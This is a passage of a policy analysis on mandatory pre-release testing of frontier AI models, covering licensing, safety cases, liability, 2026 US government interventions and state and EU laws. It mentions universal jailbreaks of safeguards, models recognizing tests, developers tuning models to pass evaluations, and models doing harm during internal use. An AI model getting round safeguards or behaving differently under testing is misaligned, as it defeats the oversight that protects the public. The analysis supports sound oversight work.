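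Unlike a fixed window, licensing can stop a model that fails its tests. Its main drawback is that it can also hold back good products. By the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag," because British doctors could prescribe beta-blockers for high blood pressure years before American doctors could. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to a worldwide slowdown. The lag also spared Americans some harmful drugs, such as practolol, a beta-blocker that Britain allowed and the United States kept out. Doctors later found that it damaged some patients' eyes.

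Officials who approve products have a reason to be slow. If they approve a dangerous product, they may have to explain themselves to Congress, but the families of people who die waiting for a good one rarely know whom to blame. Officials who licensed AI models would probably face the same pressure.

More staff can shorten the wait. In the early 1990s the FDA typically took about two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to target times for its reviews. Once the agency accepts an application, the target is now about 10 months for most new drugs and six for urgent ones, and missing it doesn't mean automatic approval. These targets may still have distorted decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months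 before a deadline more often had safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

A license also gives the government a power it can abuse, for instance by delaying a company that has criticized it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei still wants the government to be able to block frontier models, much as aviation regulators can ground airplanes. He would limit this power to four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Anthropic's framework lists further protections, such as making the regulator go to court.

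But courts can make the power too weak. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill would require a court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of releasing the model.

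Developers can evade licensing by keeping each model just below the threshold for review, or by releasing a big improvement as a series of small updates. They can also use a model internally without applying for a license.

### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that its model can't give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. It would have to show either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its filters block dangerous answers. If it relies on filters, it would also have to describe how it tried to defeat them. The regulator looks for the weakest step in the argument, and the developer has to delay the release until it has repaired the argument.

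This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Representative Celeste Maloy made a similar point in November 2026 when she presented an outline for an AI bill, saying companies "ought to be able to show they’ve done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A developer with a weak case can choose how to improve it, by testing longer, strengthening the filters or releasing the model to fewer people.

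Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can be written without a serious search for hazards. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the fire hazard. An AI developer with a launch date to meet could similarly start by assuming its model is safe.

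Test results can also be weaker evidence than they look. *nostalgebraist's shortform* describes how one developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide training until the model passed most of them. This nearly guarantees that the released model will pass, so the results reveal less about how it behaves elsewhere. A regulator would need some tests that the developer hasn't seen.

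### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators stationed at a company can see much more than those who receive a model shortly before launch. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent teams of federal examiners at the companies with the most advanced models, like those at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while developers are still building them. They could also notice if a company was giving testers a weak snapshot of the model or cutting a test short.

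A company can still keep examiners out of important meetings, and examiners who work beside its staff for years may come to see things its way. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Khan expects a similar problem with AI, because an agency would have to hire from the developers and many of those hires would later go back.

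The problem is worse if the insiders work for the company itself, as some do in aircraft certification. Congress first required this certification in 1926, when crashes were common, and created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. A new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years to certify. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to do much of the work on its behalf.

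A long review can still fail if crucial information doesn't reach the right officials. The FAA took five years to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an older aircraft that Boeing was rushing out to compete with Airbus. New software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the United States grounded the plane for 20 months. House committee investigators partly blamed conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

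Private evaluators would have a similar conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic warned about this in its June framework, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund. Khan asks whether the government needs private evaluators at all when there are only about five frontier developers.

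### Fines and liability

Cutting testing short gains a lab 20 in the two-lab example, so a fine of more than 20 would deter it if the lab were sure to pay. If regulators catch only half of violations, the fine has to exceed 40. In general, if $p$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the fine, the lab tests properly only when

$$pF > 20.$$

If regulators catch 10% of violations, the fine has to exceed 200, twice the prize. But if examiners inside the lab catch 95%, a fine of just over 21 is enough.

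Fixed fines are too small to deter companies the size of Anthropic, which was earning about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A $10 million fine would equal about 80 minutes of that revenue. Anthropic's framework recommends penalties that rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. It also suggests that a regulator could bar a developer from releasing more models until the developer corrects a violation. This might deter a lab more than a fine would, because the lab would lose the lead it had hoped to gain.

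Liability doesn't require an official to decide how long a lab should test. In the two-lab example, a lab that had to pay for all 900 of the harm to outsiders would expect to pay another 90 if it cut testing short. That would turn its gain of 20 into a loss of 70, so it would test for a long time.

But suppose the lab can pay no more than 150. The extra 10 percentage points of risk add only 15 to its expected payments, so it still gains 5 by cutting its testing short. Liability would deter the lab only if it could pay more than 200. The government could require insurance to cover the difference, which would give insurers a reason to check the testing themselves. Victims also have to prove that the model caused their loss. If they succeed only one time in five, the extra expected payments fall from 90 to 18, which is again too little to deter the lab.

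Even the largest developers couldn't pay for the worst accidents. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion, more than ten times OpenAI's reported valuation. Companies can also put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Khan adds that paying for a catastrophe afterward doesn't undo it.

Liability has been politically difficult too. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that included it, and three later state bills left it out (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that liability has since returned in an outline for a federal law, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

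### Paying for tests

In the two-lab example, the government could also pay each lab slightly more than 20 to test for a long time. That would cost taxpayers just over 40 and cut outsiders' expected losses by 180. Voters still may not want to pay some of the world's most valuable companies to be careful. A developer could also collect the money for tests it would have run anyway.

The payment would have to depend on how long or how well the lab tests. Covering the testers' wages wouldn't change the outcome in the example, because the lab cuts testing short to get ahead, not to save on wages.

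Governments can make each day of testing more useful by funding outside evaluators and harder benchmarks. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI give grants to testing organizations. Khan thinks such grants are probably necessary, but warns that whoever awards them will influence which methods survive. The other policies also depend on these organizations, so a government would need to start funding them before its testing rules take effect.

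### Where AI differs from drugs and aircraft

Drug companies sell the same drug for years after approval, and airlines may fly a type of aircraft for decades, but Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days. If a review took 10 months, as it does for most new drugs, a developer working at that pace could finish about four more generations before customers received the first. Amodei estimates that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, including trials. Applying that schedule to frontier AI would stop most releases.

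Regulators of drugs and aircraft also have better methods. A drug trial can compare thousands of patients who took a medicine with similar patients who didn't. Aircraft engineers have to show that a catastrophic failure of a system would happen only roughly once in a billion flight hours. They can't fly that many hours in tests, so they combine the failure rates of parts with an understanding of how the parts work together. Nobody understands the inside of a frontier model well enough to do this. Unlike a drug or an aircraft, a model may also recognize that it is being tested.

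Other differences strengthen the case for testing AI before release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way regulators can recall pills or ground aircraft. Drug and aircraft makers also lose customers after an accident, but the victims of an AI accident may never have been the developer's customers.

### The case against mandatory testing

Delaying a release can lead to deaths. Suppose a new model helps researchers find a medicine that will save 10,000 people a year. If waiting 60 days for the model delays the medicine by 60 days, about 1,600 more people die. Hospitals and small businesses would also wait longer for tools that find holes in their software, and criminals with a comparable model could exploit those holes in the meantime.

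A law can reduce the harm from delay by giving scientists and defenders early access while tests continue. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose two or three weeks of voluntary testing by CAISI, after which the government would warn the people at risk and help pay for their defenses. The wait then gives defenders a head start, but early access works less well for a small hospital or a lone researcher that nobody thinks to invite. Most users, though, could keep using the previous model, so they would lose only the improvement for 60 days.

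The tests are also immature. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI speeds up its own development. A license based on poor tests could hold back safe models and give the public false confidence in dangerous ones. Amodei thinks that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the main risks, and that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. He has changed his mind about the timing, but clearer risks don't make the tests any better. The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to let a single score decide whether a model is released, but a weaker reason to deny testers more time and access, since they need both to develop better tests.

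Agencies may also lack the staff to review models promptly. Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argues that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval." But three or four teams could keep up if five developers each released a model every ten weeks, or 26 models a year in total, and each review took a team six weeks. Finding good people for those teams would be harder. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan, who expects the scarce experts to cost more than the computing. Fees on developers could pay for the reviewers, as industry fees do at the FDA.

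Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture," meaning that it wants rules that only companies like it can easily follow. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of that size can afford a few evaluators. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although opening a restaurant is much easier than training a frontier model.

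This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it starts to compete with the leaders. Large developers can also influence the content of the tests, because regulators depend on their expertise. Publishing the methods and leaving the final decision to public officials would help, but developers would still know more than their regulators.

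Finally, no fixed window suits every model. Sixty days is far too long for a minor update and may be too short for a model with new skills in biology. It would be dangerous if it delayed the repair of a broken safeguard. A law could exempt urgent repairs, set a short minimum for other major releases and let the reviewer extend it for a stated reason. It should also require comparing each update with the last reviewed model, so that a developer can't avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. These exceptions would make the rule fairer but also give developers more grounds to dispute how it applies to them.

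### When a check at release comes too late

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that even a perfect test before release could come too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, according to Axios. He expects a capable model with bad aims to do harm during training or internal tests. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because a rule about releases would not have covered the internal prototype mainly responsible.

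In the two-lab example, suppose half of the extra risk from short testing comes from training and internal use, which a release rule doesn't cover. Longer testing before release then lowers each lab's accident risk from 12% to 7%, rather than to 2%. Outsiders' expected loss falls from 216 to 126, rather than to 36, so the rule prevents half of the avoidable harm.

Delaying release could also widen the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI that everyone else has, as AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns. The public would know less about current capabilities, and developers would have stronger tools than anyone who might check on them. The post tentatively recommends against delaying releases unless development slows too. This seems right as a warning against relying on delay alone, but it would be a poor reason to release a model that could help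 people make biological weapons.

A rule that covered the earlier dangers would need several checks:

- Before a large training run, the developer would forecast what the model may be able to do and show that it can contain the model and protect it from theft.
- During training, evaluators would test snapshots whenever computing use or measured ability had grown by a set amount.
- Before staff use the model, the developer would show that it can monitor the model and shut it down. Letting thousands of agents work with internet access would require stronger evidence than letting a few researchers use the model in isolation.
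- Dangerous evaluations would need containment rules of their own, because testing can itself cause an accident.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for a similar shift toward earlier evaluations, better forecasts before training and more security throughout development. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate to require independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. Anthropic's 24-hour review before it opened Mythos Preview to staff was a very short, voluntary check of this kind.

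These checks would be harder to enforce than a release date, because a company can start using a model internally without telling anyone. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that unclear definitions in US and EU rules could let internal systems escape oversight. They also warn that a company can keep changing a system after it passes a one-time check. Regular reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic proposes risk reports at least every six months, but at its recent pace it could release two more generations of models between reports.

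A government would therefore need developers to notify it before major steps, and probably examiners inside the companies to check that they do. This would be expensive and intrusive. Examiners would see valuable secrets, which rivals or foreign spies might try to steal from them, and frequent checks could slow safety research as well as the companies' other work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. If they are right, a cheaper rule that covers only releases would miss the most capable systems when the fewest people know what those systems can do.

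METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, because it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. Earlier checks can't fully replace it, since developers often add or change filters just before launch, and outsiders find ways around them that staff never tried.

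## How the US government reviewed and delayed releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government kept most users from accessing Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models for two to three weeks, although no federal law required testing before release. Officials had voluntary agreements with developers and a new executive order. They used an export-control letter to hold back Anthropic's models and a White House request to hold back OpenAI's.

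### Agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the government access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and other frontier developers had no such agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The government's testers then worked for the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that companies submit safety tests to the government. His administration later renamed the institute CAISI and seemed likely to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, as Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

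Mythos Preview made officials more interested in testing. Ball and Frazier note that AISI found the model could sometimes carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the government renegotiated two older agreements. All five let the government evaluate models before release and study them afterward. CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall, because the administration had reportedly pushed out his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, after four days.

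The agreements gave CAISI more models to test but no power to withhold any from release. By early May the administration was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to models with strong hacking skills.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the program should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

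1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. Officials measure the model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting other agencies.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
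4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as 30 days of testing before public release. If public release came two weeks after that, the government would have had the model for more than six weeks by then. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order.

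The benchmark covers only hacking. CAISI could still test a model's knowledge of biological weapons under its own agreements, but the order doesn't ask anyone to hold a model back for such a test. Trump also told agencies to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. He set aside no new money for any of this.

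The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Officials can't fix the first problem under the order, because it rules out using the process as a basis for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

### The export-control order on Anthropic

Ten days later, the government stopped a release without using the new process. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either model.

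Anthropic shut the models down for everyone in response to Lutnick's order, although the order did not require a withdrawal and Americans could legally have kept using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

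Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments," since nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards perfect. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law.

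On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On June 30 he dropped the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW summarized. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

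### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license because its product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

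Export law normally covers things sent abroad, such as a machine or a design. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it involves a "release" of the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees its answers but never receives its parameters. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

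The department could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export.

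The order was also much broader than the danger it cited. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied worldwide and covered even Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis to the fear of foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

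Even if courts accepted the theory, export law would be a clumsy way to require testing. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could keep selling an untested model to Americans. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic might have used this exemption. It seems to fit an open-weight model even better.

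### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 he spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release to partners the government approved. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

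OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview of the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer." OpenAI later described a milder process, in which it sent names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The difference matters legally but perhaps not much in practice, because two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI would have taken a large risk by selling the model to a company that officials objected to.

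OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process "keeps the best tools from users," including people who defend computer systems, and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had accepted the preview as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

That release came on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The government probably caused most of this delay, but OpenAI had already thought it might need to stagger the launch. It hadn't expected such a small group of customers or government approval for each one.

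During the preview, CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light," but it did not report what CAISI had found. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

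More is known about what other testers found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help.

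AISI also looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. In every round of testing it found some that worked on hacking requests, often within hours. Real attackers would probably need longer because, unlike AISI, they can't see how OpenAI's filters reach their decisions. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

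OpenAI released the model anyway. A month earlier, the government had acted against Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak, although Anthropic said nobody had found a universal one. The government may have had good reasons to treat the models differently. OpenAI had fixed specific weaknesses, Sol seemed slightly less capable than Mythos 5, and officials may have had classified information. But officials published no standard explaining why the Fable 5 jailbreak justified a shutdown when the findings about OpenAI's model didn't prevent its launch.

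| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, with Commerce also involved |
| Form | A binding license requirement | A request |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated concern | Use by foreign military intelligence | Hacking skills similar to those of Mythos |
| Effect | No access for anyone at first | Access for about 20 companies at first |
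| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

Developers were unsure which agency was in charge, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also report that critics worry officials could use such a regime to favor some companies, and that the others would have no way to appeal.

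### The unpublished framework of August

The process that Trump ordered in June was supposed to replace these improvised decisions. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on August 3 it had finished the testing framework, but did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it. An official said the work had met its deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. The tests are voluntary and measure how well a model can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

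The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark classified. Developers could train their models on published questions, and criminals might learn from them. But the government could still publish how long a review normally takes, what access testers need and how a company becomes a trusted partner, since none of this would reveal the questions.

This secrecy makes later releases hard to judge. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to US testers, but not to AISI, before its September release. METR's testing window for Mythos 5.2 was long enough for a 30-day government test too, but outsiders can't tell whether the government ran one. They also can't tell whether the order covered either model or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since it gives no threshold.

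### What the president can require

Ball and Frazier argued in May that the president probably had no power to make developers submit models for vetting. The most promising law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had used for his testing requirement. Its main purpose is to let the government get goods it needs for national defense, for instance by making a factory fill a military order first. It also lets officials collect information from companies, but Ball and Frazier think this means things like inspecting records to find weak points in supply chains. They think it would have to be stretched considerably to make developers hand over unreleased models to be tested for dangers. They see even weaker support in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many sanctions, and the Communications Act of 1934.

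They did not discuss export law, which Lutnick used five weeks later. His order showed that the government could in practice stop a release with a legal theory that many lawyers doubted. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day. A developer losing sales every day has good reason to settle quickly, even if it would probably win in court a year later.

But Ball and Frazier may still be right. An order that a company obeys under protest may still be unlawful, and neither provision that Lutnick cited mentions testing models before release. The executive order makes the process voluntary, so it doesn't rely on the power they doubted. If their reading is right, Congress would have to create any general duty to test, as several bills would do.

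Ball and Frazier proposed two or three weeks of voluntary testing, which is close to what happened with GPT-5.6. They expected developers to agree because no company wants to be responsible for a cyberattack after skipping federal tests. They also hoped a voluntary system would prevent a mandatory one. OpenAI had a stronger reason to agree, since it had just seen the government act against its main competitor.

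### Who sets the standard and who judges by it

The NSA director has too much control over the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director helps set the secret standard and then decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed a new way of hacking, for example, the NSA could clear a dangerous model, and nobody outside the government would know which test had failed.

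Under the order, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security also help develop the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials before deciding. The NSA is a sensible choice in some ways, because few organizations know as much about hacking. But all of these officials work for the same president, so consulting them does not provide an outside check on the result.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centers would take additional time and money, though much less than building a new agency. The federation also wants NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, to publish criteria for trusted partners,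 since the order contains none. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and without criteria, a company that is turned down can't tell whether officials treated it fairly.

The administration argues that this arrangement protects the country without slowing its AI industry. In the order, Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation," while acknowledging that advanced models create new security concerns. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defenses and keep the United States ahead. Informal action can also be fast. Officials began limiting access to GPT-5.6 within days of asking, whereas a law might have taken Congress years.

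Speed is a real advantage when models' hacking skills improve as much as they did in the spring of 2026, but it is a weaker reason to keep the rules secret after they were finished in August. For those worried about burdensome regulation, an unpredictable order that takes a product away from all its users burdens a company more than a published 30-day wait, which it can plan for.

### More testing or only delay

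The pressure on OpenAI led to more testing before general release. Besides CAISI's work, SecureBio checked the safeguards against biological misuse after the preview began, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Four private red teams had started on June 3. They had 36 days before the public got the model, instead of the 23 they would have had if OpenAI had released it to everyone on June 26. For the imagined team that runs 4,000 sessions a day, those 13 extra days would lower the highest plausible rate of an unseen fault from about 1 in 31,000 sessions to 1 in 48,000.

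That is a modest gain, and some of the testing would have happened anyway, because OpenAI had planned to keep attacking the model's safeguards after launch. The delay mainly gave it a chance to fix weaknesses before millions of people could exploit them. Having officials approve each customer added no tests, but it limited who could misuse the model in the meantime.

The order against Anthropic produced more delay than testing. The company and CAISI examined the new filter, but it targeted a technique that apparently helped attackers little. Meanwhile, the partners using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access for at least two weeks and had to use older models. Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access could prove more useful than the filter, because it applies to future models and lets testers find problems before anyone depends on the product.

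Neither episode gave developers a clear reason to test longer voluntarily. Government and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, and Anthropic still lost the model three days later. OpenAI had shown its model to officials for a month and still had to limit the release, though its cooperation may have earned it a request instead of an order. A company could conclude that good relations with the White House would protect its next launch better than another month of testing. It also had no assurance that officials would hold its rivals back for as long.

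## Laws and bills on testing in the United States and the European Union

California requires developers of frontier models to publish a policy on testing and to follow it, but each developer decides what to commit to in its policy. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union requires the tests themselves. Congress has not passed such a law, although its members introduced increasingly strict bills in the second half of 2026.

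The table compares the three laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those training models with over $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as California | Those whose models pose "systemic risk," presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Those above $10^{26}$ operations, with the heaviest duties for a handful of the largest |
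| What they must test | Catastrophic risks, by their own methods | Much the same as California | Systemic risks, including by red teaming | Catastrophic risks, under a policy that meets federal minimums |
| Who tests | The developer | The developer | The developer and usually outside evaluators | The developer, with licensed outside verifiers for the largest |
| How long before release | No minimum | No minimum | Adequate time for evaluators | No minimum |
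| Internal use | The policy must cover it, and the state receives risk summaries | The policy must cover it | Partly covered | Covered |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The commerce secretary can, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
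| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Never left committee |

### Policies that developers write themselves

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS calls this requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says none of the newer state bills include it.

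Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, but it can wait until release to do so, when it is too late for an outsider to point out that the tests were too short.

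There is a reasonable argument for leaving so much to the companies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, writes that lawmakers who act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it, so California can write better rules later.

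The weakness of SB 53 is that a company can comply while disclosing very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, whose published framework describes its precautions only in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail in its competitors' frameworks.

SB 53 can discourage a company from promising a specific amount of testing time. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to give outside testers 30 days with each model, while a rival promises only "appropriate" testing. If both give testers three days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The first developer could pay at most $1 million for one violation, which Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes in August 2026.

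According to CSIS, California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire a third-party evaluator, but removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. A similar requirement in New York's bill met fierce opposition, and the signed version left it out.

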